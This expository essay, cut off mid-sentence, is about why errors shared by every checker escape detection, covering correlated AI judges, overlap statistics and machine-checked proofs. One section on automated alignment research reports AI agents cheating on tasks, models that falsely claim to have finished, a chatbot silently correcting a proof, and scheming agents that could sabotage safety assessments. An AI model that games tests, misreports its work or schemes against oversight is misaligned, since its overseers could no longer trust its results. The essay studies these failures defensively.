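# The limits of detecting a blind spot that every available checker shares

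## What a shared blind spot is and why more checking may not reveal it

A shared blind spot is a kind of error that every available checker misses, however often they look. Checkers who share one agree with each other, and their agreement looks the same as that of checkers who are right. The philosopher Alistair Isaac discusses a parable that measurement specialists tell about this in *Escape from Zanzibar* (2022). A retired sea captain in Zanzibar fires a gun every day at noon. A tourist asks him how he knows the time, and he says he sets his watch by the clock in the watchmaker's window. Later the tourist asks the watchmaker how he knows his clocks are right, and the watchmaker says he sets them by the captain's gun.

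The gun and the clocks could all be twenty minutes slow and still agree perfectly. A second watchmaker who set clocks by the same gun would add another agreeing clock but no information about the true time. Isaac uses "Zanzibar" for any set of measurements that fit each other but have no independent contact with reality. Physics has had real cases, including a run of speed-of-light measurements from 1935 to 1941 that converged on a value 17 kilometres per second too low. Comparing measurements with background theory or other instruments can break up a small Zanzibar, but the wider set that results can itself be a Zanzibar.

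A *checker* here is any person, method, instrument or AI model that someone uses to judge whether a piece of work is right. A *blind spot* is a kind of error that a checker misses no matter how many times it checks, unlike a slip that it misses on one reading and catches on the next. Whether a blind spot is shared depends on which checkers are available. For example, a radio tuned to the BBC would have revealed the error to both men in Zanzibar.

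An *unknown unknown* is a possibility nobody has thought of, such as a disturbance to an experiment that no physicist has imagined. If physicists know that a disturbance affects the apparatus but not how much, its effect is a known unknown. Shared blind spots often come from unknown unknowns, but they can also arise when checkers know that a kind of error exists and still fail to recognise it.

The psychologist Michael Smithson points out in *How can we know unknown unknowns?* that I cannot coherently name something I am unaware of, since naming it would make me aware of it. He concludes that only someone else can attribute a current unknown unknown to us, and recommends the company of people whose knowledge differs from ours. That is good advice for one person or one research group, but it cannot be followed when everyone who could be consulted has the same gap. A person can still coherently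 believe that they are missing something, without saying what.

The usual remedy is an *independent check*, one whose errors have different causes from those of earlier checks. Separate checks are not automatically independent in this sense. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that supervises AI agents, distinguishes structural independence from the stronger property that two components fail in uncorrelated ways. In its example, a model writes both a program and its test. If the model overlooks the same case in both, the program passes. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes the same hazard in AI-assisted economic theory, where one model proposes a lemma and another tries to refute it. If both accept the same flawed step, the flaw goes undetected.

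Checking the checker can fail in the same way. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) reports an attempt to screen automatic checks built from provisions of the EU AI Act. A check passed only if it agreed often enough with a reference AI judge on cases that were not used to build it. Agreement on earlier cases predicted agreement on later ones very well, so the screen did measure how closely a check matched the judge. But the judge came from the same population of models as the panel under suspicion, so a check that matched the judge also shared its blind spots. A stricter threshold only selected checks that matched the judge more closely.

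Where no independent check exists, the only evidence left is an *indirect signal*, an observation that suggests checkers are missing something without showing what it is. Isaac extends the parable to such a case. The watchmaker hears the gun when his clocks read 12:08. He can reset his clocks to the gun, split the difference at 12:04, or conclude that the gun does not track noon at all, perhaps because the captain fires it when he is hungry. He can infer from the mismatch that something is wrong, but not which response is right.

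### Ten checkers and a flaw that none of them can see

Suppose ten checkers examine the same work and each misses 20% of its flaws. If their misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss a given flaw is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

Now suppose that 5% of flaws are invisible to all ten checkers. Each checker can still miss exactly 20% overall if it misses all of the invisible flaws and a fraction *q* of the rest, where 0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.20, which makes *q* about 15.8%. Individually, these checkers are as good as the first ten, but as a panel they miss at least 5% of flaws, far more than the first panel does.

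| Number of checkers | Flaws all of them miss, with independent misses | Flaws all of them miss, with 5% invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.00% |

The second and third checkers are well worth having. After about the fifth, extra checkers of the same sort add almost nothing, and even a thousand would leave the shared 5% undetected.

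The panel's own records would not reveal this. Suppose the work contains 1,000 flaws, 50 of which are invisible to every checker. The panel's combined list contains the other 950, each checker found about 800 of those, and their misses on the list look independent. A panel with no blind spot would produce the same list from work with only 950 flaws. Anyone calculating from the list would put each checker's miss rate at 15.8% and conclude that almost no flaws had escaped.

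A shared blind spot does not require a strong correlation between checkers' misses. In this example, the misses of any two checkers correlate at only 0.21, near the bottom of the 0.2 to 0.54 range that *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gives for AI systems reviewing astrophysics papers. Correlations of this size are compatible with a shared blind spot, but they do not show that those reviewers have one.

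Dung and Mai (2025) calculate in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten AI safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures coincided perfectly. They also check seven techniques for making AI safe against seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively conclude that many of the conditions threaten several techniques at once. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies the same reasoning to code review, where the writer and the reviewer are often models from one family. As their errors become more correlated, the rate at which both miss a bug approaches the rate at which either one misses it alone.

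### Whether, where and how much

The example combines three questions that are separate in real cases: whether a shared blind spot exists, where it lies, and how much it hides. Answering one may not answer the others. The watchmaker who hears the gun at 12:08 learns that there is an error but not whose it is. Someone might also have good historical grounds for thinking that a field misses a fair amount without knowing what it misses.

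An estimate of how much checkers miss can be a *floor*, meaning they miss at least this much, or a *ceiling*, meaning they miss at most this much. Floors are much easier to get. Isaac notes that the scatter among repeated measurements sets a lower bound on their total uncertainty, because any unnoticed bias in the apparatus adds further uncertainty. Repeating the measurements more times cannot turn that into an upper bound. A ceiling has to cover errors that nobody has noticed, so it always requires some assumption about them. In the ten-checker example, the assumption that failed was independence.

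People who want to rely on a piece of work usually need the ceiling.

### Why the question is now practical

AI models now carry out and review research, including work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) describes using AI to speed up safety research as the AI companies' main alignment strategy. Some of this already works. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that devised training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For all ten, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven failures for which experienced human researchers had contributed ideas, the agents'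 best method also beat the best human one, although the humans had no chance to revise theirs.

In the same study, automated monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and Claude Opus 4.8 again confirmed the suspected cases. So at least about 2.4% of the attempts involved cheating, but this figure would miss any kind of cheating that Claude Opus 4.8 does not recognise.

All of that work was scored by benchmarks, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider research that no benchmark can score in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They examine a plan in which today's AI agents help to establish that the next generation is safe, that generation does the same for its successor, and so on towards systems far more capable than people. At each step, the researchers combine their evidence into an overall safety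 assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Scheming agents could sabotage the plan, or it could fail openly because nobody finds a way to make the next agent safe. The paper sets aside both possibilities and examines how honest work could lead to a confident but wrong assessment.

The argument starts from *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Fuzziness alone does little harm, since people reliably recognise a picture of a bus even though nobody can fully specify what makes it one. Judging what an experiment implies about an untested AI system is harder, because researchers cannot safely put a dangerous system where it could do serious harm. They study substitutes instead, such as honesty tests or deliberately flawed small models,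 and must decide how much these show about the untested system. If human judges err in a consistent direction here, agents trained on their approval will learn the error, and the same judges will approve it on review.

A separate failure can occur even when every individual result is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming, all of which assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. In an invented numerical example, the agent is initially equally likely to be scheming or harmless, and each paper is certain to be reassuring if the agent is harmless and 50% likely to be reassuring if it is scheming. Ten independent reassuring papers lower the probability of scheming to about one in a thousand. But if there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is false, and all ten papers would then be reassuring whether or not the agent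 was scheming, the probability is nearly 5%, and a hundred more papers of the same kind would leave it there. Real dependencies can be harder to find than this one, because a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated.

Human research has these weaknesses too. The paper gives five reasons why AI research may have them worse:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are concentrated among those they don't.
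- Agents may make mistakes unlike human ones. An agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so tell the model under examination what the test is for. A reviewer could spot that one, but models can also pick up much subtler clues about who wrote a text.
- Agents have weights, training data and training methods in common, so their errors are more correlated than those of different people.
- They produce so much that reviewers must hurry, and the links between results multiply.
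- Some of their arguments may be beyond human ability to evaluate at all.

In most sciences, a shared mistake would come to light over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Pfau, one of the paper's four authors, has argued in an online comment that human science is reliable less because of individual judgement than because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that a field loses this cross-check when one model, or a few closely related ones, does the research. Alignment is harder still because the decisive test may be the deployment itself. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the same institute, calls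 such tasks "unsafe to verify".

The argument coherently explains how errors could escape detection, and the arithmetic of correlated evidence is not in dispute. It does not establish how often errors escape. The paper cites test results in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. Somebody caught those errors, and Bowkis and colleagues grant that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. A less harmful outcome than false confidence is also possible. Readers who know that some AI-written research is wrong can discount all of it, which slows progress. But the right discount depends on how much of the research is wrong, and a shared blind spot hides that amount.

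Carlsmith proposed a way forward in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, published in April 2025, a year before the paper appeared. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some of it aims to improve a number. Some is what he calls normal science, which experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof can check. The rest is conceptual research, which people can test only by thinking and arguing about it, and he considers humanity's record at this weak. He proposes automating the checkable research first, since much alignment work is of that kind, and then using much of that automated labour to find out how far to trust AI with conceptual research.

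Several of the experiments he suggests bear on blind spots. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can reach those results with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people who missed the mistakes to notice them. They could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still mark, to estimate how it would do on problems too hard for anyone to mark. He does not promise that these experiments will succeed. A scheming model could distort the evidence, and he accepts that combining many results into a safety case is itself partly conceptual work.

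Chen and colleagues' results support the first half of this proposal, but they say their findings may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Their agents had nothing to aim at when a failure had no benchmark, either because it was new or because it had been too minor in weaker models to justify one. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) counts designing benchmarks and metrics as conceptual work for this reason, and describes it as often the hardest part of current experimental practice. So choosing what to measure is a likely place for a shared blind spot, and it is not in the part of the work that is easiest to automate.

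Like Carlsmith, Bowkis and colleagues treat proofs and experimental code as comparatively easy to check, and they propose similar experiments on tasks that an expert can judge and a novice cannot. They are more doubtful than Carlsmith that the results would extend to tasks nobody can judge. In each experiment, someone outside the test knows the right answer. Help that lets novices judge what experts can may also let experts judge tasks that no expert can judge now, but the experiments cannot confirm this because nobody can check the answers to those harder tasks.

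## What can be proved about a group of checkers that all miss the same thing

When nobody can tell which answers are correct, a panel of checkers can rely only on its own verdicts. Logic alone sets some limits on what those verdicts can show, whoever the checkers are. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) derives several of these limits from a simple model of what a checker can tell apart.

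In the model, each item leaves some impression on the checker, and items that leave the same impression belong to the same class. A colour-blind inspector of red and green apples has one class where other inspectors have two. Every item falls into exactly one class, so the classes form a *partition* of the items. Mahran assumes that an item affects what the checker does only through the impression it leaves. If *P*(*s*) is the impression that item *s* leaves and *E* is the step from impression to verdict, then the verdict is *E*(*P*(*s*)). Two items with *P*(*s*₁) = *P*(*s*₂) must therefore get the same verdict.

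A checker therefore cannot discover its own blind spot by examining items one at a time and reporting on itself. Suppose it cannot tell a sound study from a flawed one. Its report depends only on its impressions, so it gives the same report after reading either study, and the report cannot show that they differ. This is true of verdicts, confidence scores, written explanations and statements of doubt. The proof nearly restates the assumption. Like Smithson on unknown unknowns, Mahran concludes that a checker can learn of its blind spot only from another checker that can distinguish the items it confuses.

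A panel can tell two items apart if at least one member can. Mahran calls the resulting partition the *join* of the members' partitions. Anything the members conclude by pooling their impressions depends only on the classes of the join, so the argument about self-reports applies to the panel as if it were a single checker. If no member can tell the sound study from the flawed one, no vote, discussion or analysis of their combined records will reveal the difference.

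A new checker adds something to the panel exactly when it separates at least one pair of items that no existing member separates. This also follows from the join, since the panel separates exactly the pairs that at least one member separates.

### Four studies and two kinds of reader

Suppose four studies differ in whether their statistics are sound and whether they measured the right thing. Only study A deserves acceptance.

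| Study | Statistics | Measurement | Class for a statistics reader | Class for a measurement reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sound | right | A or B | A or C |
| B | sound | wrong | A or B | B or D |
| C | flawed | right | C or D | A or C |
| D | flawed | wrong | C or D | B or D |

A reader who sees only the statistics must treat A and B alike, so she either accepts a bad study or rejects a good one. A thousand such readers would sort the studies into the same two classes as one reader does. They might catch each other's arithmetic errors, which the model leaves out, but they still couldn't tell A from B. A reader who sees only the measurement does no better alone, because she can't tell A from C. Together, one reader of each kind can tell all four studies apart.

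The panel still has to use what its members can see. If ten statistics readers and one measurement reader vote on study B, it passes by ten votes to one. A rule that rejects a study when anyone objects would accept only A. A newcomer can also meet the criterion without being useful, for instance by sorting studies by typeface. The statistics readers cannot easily tell that newcomer from the measurement expert, since both claim to see a difference between studies that look the same to the statistics readers.

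Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove a probabilistic version of this for AI agents that screen papers or documents before a human assessor sees them. They assume that the agents' outputs depend on the truth about each item only through a shared representation of it, such as its statistics. If 20% of studies with sound statistics measured the wrong thing, any rule for combining the agents' outputs gets at least 20% of those studies wrong, however many agents there are. The agents could not discover this minimum error rate themselves, because their outputs would be the same if 2% or 90% of those studies had measured the wrong thing.

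### What agreement leaves open

The same difficulty affects attempts to work out accuracy from agreement, without an *answer key* (a set of answers taken as correct). Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, give the equation that connects the two for yes/no questions. If two checkers have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and both err on a fraction *e*₁₂ of the questions, the fraction on which they agree is

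*a* = 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*e*₁₂.

They agree when both are right or both are wrong, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer.

Suppose three checkers have the same error rate *e*, and each pair agrees on 82% of the questions. If their errors are independent, both members of a pair err on *e*² of the questions, so 1 − 2*e* + 2*e*² = 0.82. This simplifies to *e*² − *e* + 0.09 = 0, so *e* is either 0.1 or 0.9. The checkers could each be right 90% of the time or 10% of the time. Reversing every answer would turn one case into the other without changing which answers agree. Platanios and colleagues exclude the 10% solution by assuming that each checker does better than chance. That is usually reasonable, though researchers in a field who reason from a false premise could do worse than chance on questions that depend on that premise.

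Now suppose that all three give the same wrong answer on a tenth of the questions and err independently at a rate *q* on the rest. They always agree on the shared tenth, so 0.1 + 0.9(1 − 2*q* + 2*q*²) = 0.82. This simplifies to *q*² − *q* + 0.1 = 0, whose solution below one half is *q* ≈ 0.113. Each checker's total error rate is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.113, or about 20%.

| What is true of the checkers | Accuracy of each | All three agree | Unanimous answers that are wrong |
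|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, better than chance | 90% | 73% | 0.1% |
| Independent errors, worse than chance | 10% | 73% | 99.9% |
| Same wrong answer on a tenth of questions | about 80% | 73% | about 14% |

The rate at which all three checkers agree doesn't distinguish the cases, because the pairwise rates fix it at 73%. If half the true answers are "yes" and the checkers do equally well on "yes" and "no" questions, the full record of their answers has the same statistics in all three cases. Yet their unanimous answers would be wrong about once in 700 in the first row and once in seven in the last.

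A larger panel would show a little more. Twenty independent checkers with 90% accuracy would all agree on about 12% of the questions, compared with 18% for twenty who share a wrong answer on a tenth of them. With enough questions, the extra agreement would reveal that something makes the checkers agree, but not whether they all get that tenth wrong or all get it right because it is easy. If they all get it right, their accuracy is back to about 90%. Chang and Zhang's theorem covers every such case. The same answers can occur with different underlying truths, so no statistic of the answers can tell a right consensus from a wrong one. Checkers do share blocks of errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI judges were all wrong on 5.1% of items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

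Disagreement is more informative. The three checkers split on 27% of the questions, and on each of those either one or two of them must be wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least 9%, and it could be as high as 91% if they are also wrong whenever they agree. Only the lower bound is of much use, and it would fall to zero if the checkers never disagreed. As Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) writes in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, when two experts completely agree, "no possible evaluation can be excluded".

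Corrada-Emmanuel uses the asymmetry to build an alarm in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025). Two graders each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the first answer, the second or a tie. One used the three grades 5, 10 and 10 times, and the other used them 4, 18 and 3 times. Corrada-Emmanuel checked every possible count of each grade in the answer key, and under none of them could both graders be at least 50% accurate on all three grades. So at least one grader was below 50% on at least one grade, although the method cannot identify which grader. He also notes that the alarm gives no warning when all the graders share the same wrong answers.

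### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Statisticians have estimated raters' accuracy without an answer key since at least 1979, when Dawid and Skene published a method that assumes raters' errors are independent given the true answer. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger prove in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) that, under similar independence assumptions, their estimates approach the true accuracies as the data grow.

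Platanios and colleagues tested their methods on programs that sorted noun phrases into categories, for example by deciding whether Monongahela is a river. They used the correct answers only to check the estimates. With three programs and an assumption of independent errors, the estimated error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. The errors were far from independent. Without assuming independence, infinitely many sets of error rates fit how often the programs agreed, so the researchers chose the set with the least dependence between errors. With four programs, this method's estimates were off by 0.5 points on average.

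Such estimates can evidently be very good. But if the same method were given the three checkers who share a wrong answer on a tenth of the questions, it would put their accuracy at 90%, because independent errors fit the data perfectly and have no dependence at all. "As little dependence as possible" is an *identifying assumption*, one that links what people observed to what they did not and that the data cannot test. (*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) disputes the general formula that Platanios and colleagues give for independent errors. The 90% and 10% solutions above do not depend on it, since anyone can check them by substitution.)

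Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests for a disease that no test detects perfectly. Tests that work on the same biological principle tend to fail on the same patients. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, explain that once a model allows for this dependence, the data no longer contain enough information for a unique estimate. Simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* show that ignoring the dependence biases the estimates, though they remain much better than those from treating one imperfect test as the truth.

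*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption that AI judges' errors are independent. This leaves a range of possible accuracies, which has to be narrowed by calibrating against outside evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports correlated errors even between judges from different companies and recommends using a small set of trusted examples. Both remedies need someone who can mark at least a few answers correctly, and when everyone shares a blind spot, the trusted examples may contain it too.

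### Where real checkers depart from the model

Mahran's results are exact for checkers that have fixed perception and sharp classes and see items one at a time. Real checkers differ in all three ways, so a panel has some things to try.

A new prompt, a new tool or further training can change what an AI model distinguishes. Mahran treats the altered system as a different checker, so the proof does not rule out improving a checker. For example, a model that checks a study's statistics may also notice measurement problems if it is asked whether the study measured the right thing. But whoever writes that question has already thought of the flaw. If nobody has thought of it, researchers could only vary the prompts, tools or training without a particular target and see which verdicts change.

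Mahran's model also fits language models less well than it first appears. He counts every route from input to output as perception, including plain copying. A language model that can quote its input word for word can therefore tell apart any two texts that differ, and he classes its mistakes on them as failures of competence. Suppose the reports of studies A and B differ only in the questionnaire they describe, and an AI reviewer never takes the questionnaire into account. It will miss the flaw every time, but a better prompt might get it to notice the difference. If the two reports are identical because the researchers in study B did not know their instrument was faulty, no prompt will help, and somebody has to examine the instrument.

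Classes can be blurred, and many AI models answer partly at random, but pure randomness does not help. If a checker cannot tell a study that deserves acceptance from one that does not, and accepts each independently with probability *p*, it judges both correctly with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most a quarter. If it has to judge each study correctly ten times, its chance of success falls below one in a million.

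More checking does help if checkers can detect the flaw even slightly. Suppose a checker objects to the flawed study 12% of the time and to the sound one 10% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level requires nearly 4,000 independent readings of each study. Mahran leaves open how far his results extend to checkers with this kind of partial ability.

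Finally, checkers can look at two items together. Mahran points out that a pair shown side by side is a third input, so nothing about it follows from the classes for single items. A reader who passes studies A and B separately might notice, when reading them together, that they measured different things. Checkers can try this without knowing where the blind spot is. A thousand studies make 499,500 pairs, which is too many for people to check but not for AI models. Comparing identical reports would reveal no difference, and when there is a difference, the reader would still have to judge whether it matters.

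### What a machine-checked proof rules out

In mathematics, a program can do the checking. A mathematician or an AI model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel verifies that every step follows. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a proof that passes and uses no unproved assumptions cannot be wrong unless the checking program is. This guarantee applies to the theorem as stated. Agreement between reviewers cannot provide it, because every human and AI reviewer might accept the same false step, which a sound kernel would reject.

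But the kernel "only checks proofs, not statements", according to *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). If a mathematician writes down a slightly different theorem from the one she meant, and it is true, a proof of it passes. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such mistakes in five collections of Lean problems and their variants. Their automatic tools flagged 4,833 possible defects and certified 398 of them, including false theorems and theorems that hold only because nothing can satisfy their conditions. One translation of a textbook exercise left out the requirement that a space be finite-dimensional. Others went wrong because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so that 2 − 3 = 0. In one problem, the original English statement had two variables swapped, so a more careful translation could not have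 fixed it.

Anyone who relies on the checker also has to trust the software around the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success on a theorem the kernel had not verified in the ordinary way. At least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed.

A machine-checked proof also does not show that a written proof of the same theorem is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true theorem with a false proof, which factorised *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to put that argument into Lean, the chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof. They found a similar mismatch between the written and Lean versions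 of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. The Lean version establishes the theorem, but some of its intermediate results differ from those in the paper. For example, one estimate requires control of five extra derivatives where the paper requires four. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean proof does not show the written argument to be right, but they do not claim that the written argument is wrong.

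*Grading the Graders* (2026) concludes that formal methods can move a blind spot to the theorem statement but cannot eliminate it. This helps a good deal because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so people can read them closely. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions a result in kinetic theory where human reviewers caught a statement that was only trivially true. They could catch it because they knew what the theorem was supposed to establish. Study B is a harder case because Lean could certify that its conclusion follows from its data and statistical assumptions even though the study measured the wrong thing.

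## Estimating undiscovered errors from the overlap between checkers

Reviewers who list the flaws they find leave a fuller record than reviewers who only accept or reject. If two reviewers work separately and produce nearly the same list, that suggests few flaws are left. Ecologists use the same idea, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about half the population. *drpop* (Das and Kennedy, 2021) traces the idea to John Graunt in the seventeenth century. Software engineers have used it since the 1970s to estimate how many defects remain in a program.

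### Two reviewers with 80 flaws in common

Suppose two reviewers each find 100 flaws in a long report, and 80 of those flaws are on both lists. The *Lincoln–Petersen estimate* of the total takes three steps:

1. The second reviewer found 80 of the 100 flaws on the first reviewer's list, so she seems to find about 80% of flaws.
2. If she also found about 80% of the flaws that the first reviewer missed, her 100 finds are 80% of the total, which makes the total 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125.
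3. Together they found 100 + 100 − 80 = 120 different flaws, so about 5 remain.

If two checkers list *a* and *b* flaws, with *c* in common, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*. In *Cardinalities in proofreading*, Klazar (2025) repeats George Pólya's argument for this estimate. If a text has *e* errors and two independent proofreaders find them at rates *p* and *q*, then *a* ≈ *pe*, *b* ≈ *qe* and *c* ≈ *pqe*, so *ab*/*c* ≈ *e*. Klazar proves that if the proofreaders are independent and the text has enough errors, the estimate's percentage error is very probably small. With 125 flaws and these detection rates, chance would typically shift the estimate by about three.

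If the report also contains 50 flaws that neither reviewer can see, each reviewer still finds 100, the lists still share 80, and the estimate is still 125, with 5 missed. But the true total is now 175, and the reviewers have missed 55. The second step fails because the second reviewer found 80% of the flaws on the first reviewer's list but only about 27% (20 of 75) of the rest. A longer report with the same mix of flaws would not help, because it would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

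### Why the estimate usually comes out too low

Some flaws are harder to find than others, and invisible flaws are an extreme case. A flaw that is easy for one reviewer to find is usually easy for the other too, so their lists overlap more than they would if the reviewers were independent. The estimate divides by the overlap *c*, so extra overlap lowers the estimate. If *p* and *q* are the reviewers' average detection rates, and *v* is the covariance between their chances of finding each flaw, the estimate is roughly *pq*/(*pq* + *v*) of the true total, which is too low whenever *v* is positive.

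The table shows four reports that two equally skilled reviewers could not tell apart using only their lists of flaws. In all four, each reviewer finds 100 flaws on average, and 80 flaws appear on both lists. "Obvious" flaws are those that every reviewer finds.

| Flaws in the report | Total | Found by two reviewers | Found by three | Found by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 that each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding | 125 | 120 | 124 | 125 |
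| 60 obvious, 80 with a 50% chance | 140 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| 75 obvious, 125 with a 20% chance | 200 | 120 | 136 | 187 |
| 125 with an 80% chance, 50 invisible | 175 | 120 | 124 | 125 |

The estimate can also be too high. Suppose a report has 100 statistical flaws and 100 measurement flaws. One reviewer finds 80% of the statistical flaws and 20% of the measurement flaws, and the other does the reverse. Each finds 100 flaws but they share only 32, so the estimate is about 312 when the true total is 200. False alarms on one reviewer's list also raise the estimate, as does failing to notice that two reviewers have described the same flaw in different words. So the estimate is a reasonable lower bound if somebody has removed the false alarms and matched the duplicates, and if there are grounds for thinking that the reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. Such grounds are usually easy to find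 when the reviewers have similar training.

If two copies of one AI model produced identical lists of errors, the estimated number of missed errors would be zero. Das and Kennedy point out that two identical lists contain no more information about what is missing than one list does.

### Rare finds and flattening curves

With more reviewers, the flaws that only one or two of them found are the best guide to the flaws that nobody found. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed one way to use them while breaking codes in the Second World War. The *Good–Turing estimate* uses the share of finds so far that have occurred only once as the chance that the next find will be new. Suppose ten reviewers make 400 correct reports of flaws, and 20 of those reports concern a flaw that nobody else reported. A similar eleventh reviewer would make about 40 reports, and about 5% of them, or two, should describe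 new flaws.

The statistician Anne Chao's estimate concerns how many flaws remain. If *k* reviewers have found *f*₁ flaws exactly once and *f*₂ flaws exactly twice, it puts the number missed at

((*k* − 1)/*k*) × *f*₁²/(2*f*₂).

If ten flaws in the last example were found exactly twice, the estimate is 0.9 × 400/20 = 18. The next reviewer could still add only two, because the remaining flaws are hard to find. For the two reviewers with 80 flaws in common, *f*₁ is 40 and *f*₂ is 80, and the formula gives 5 again.

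If the reviewers are equally skilled and find a flaw of given difficulty independently, Chao's formula gives the smallest number of missed flaws consistent with the expected finds. Variation in difficulty can only make the true number larger. For two reviewers, the proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the sums of *p*², *p*(1 − *p*) and (1 − *p*)² over all flaws, where *p* is the chance that a reviewer finds a given flaw. The four reports in the table meet these conditions, and two reviewers miss 5, 20, 80 and 55 flaws in them.

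A *discovery curve* plots the number of different flaws found against the number of reviewers. When it flattens, these reviewers are running out of flaws they can find. In the table, the report with 50 invisible flaws and the report without them have the same curve, which levels off at 125. For the ten checkers in the opening example, the Good–Turing and Chao estimates would both be close to zero, because hardly any flaw on their combined list would have been found by only one checker.

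A curve that keeps rising is more useful. With 125 hard flaws in the report, a third reviewer brings the total to about 136, which already exceeds the two-reviewer estimate of 125. If a flat curve starts to climb when a different sort of reviewer joins, and the new finds are real flaws, then the plateau came from the limits of the earlier reviewers. But this requires a reviewer who does not share their blind spot.

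### What every overlap estimate has to assume

Cleverer statistics cannot remove the problem, for a reason that Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, set out in general form. Each of *N* flaws has a pattern of reviewers who found it, such as "first and third but not second". With *K* reviewers there are 2ᴷ patterns, and the data can never include the pattern "found by nobody". Let *n* be the number of flaws that somebody found and π₀ the chance that a flaw escapes everyone. The likelihood, which is the probability of the data for given values of the unknowns, is the product of two parts:

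- the probability of finding *n* flaws out of *N*, which is C(*N*, *n*) π₀^(*N*−*n*) (1 − π₀)^*n*, where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* flaws from *N*
- the probability of the observed patterns among those *n* flaws.

Nearly all the data are in the patterns, but their part of the likelihood contains neither *N* nor π₀. The other part contains both unknowns but only one observation, *n*, so any pair of values for which *N*(1 − π₀) is close to *n* fits about equally well. The two reviewers found 120 flaws, which is consistent with a total of 125 and a 4% chance of escape, 175 and a 31% chance, or 200 and a 40% chance.

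Estimating π₀ requires a rule that computes it from the patterns among the flaws that were found. This rule is the identifying assumption, and for Lincoln–Petersen it is independence. A good fit to the data is no evidence for the assumption, as is also true when accuracy is estimated from agreement rates. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise against publishing any estimate when nobody can justify an assumption from how the data were produced.

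More data do not make up for a missing assumption. In one simulation, 90% of a population had a 10% chance of appearing on one list and a 13% chance of appearing on another, while the remaining 10% had chances of 76% and 99%. Both lists together missed 70% of the population. A model that correctly assumed two groups, but left their sizes and chances open, typically estimated that the lists had missed about 28%, whether the population was 2,000 or 100,000. Its 95% intervals contained the true figure at most 3% of the time. With four simulated lists, there were enough data to determine the answer for two groups. The estimate for 100,000 people then matched the true figure of 66%, but this relied on knowing that there were two groups.

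For three or more lists, a common assumption is *no highest-order interaction*. Write *n*₁₀₁ for the number of flaws found by the first and third reviewers but not the second, and so on. For three reviewers, the assumption gives

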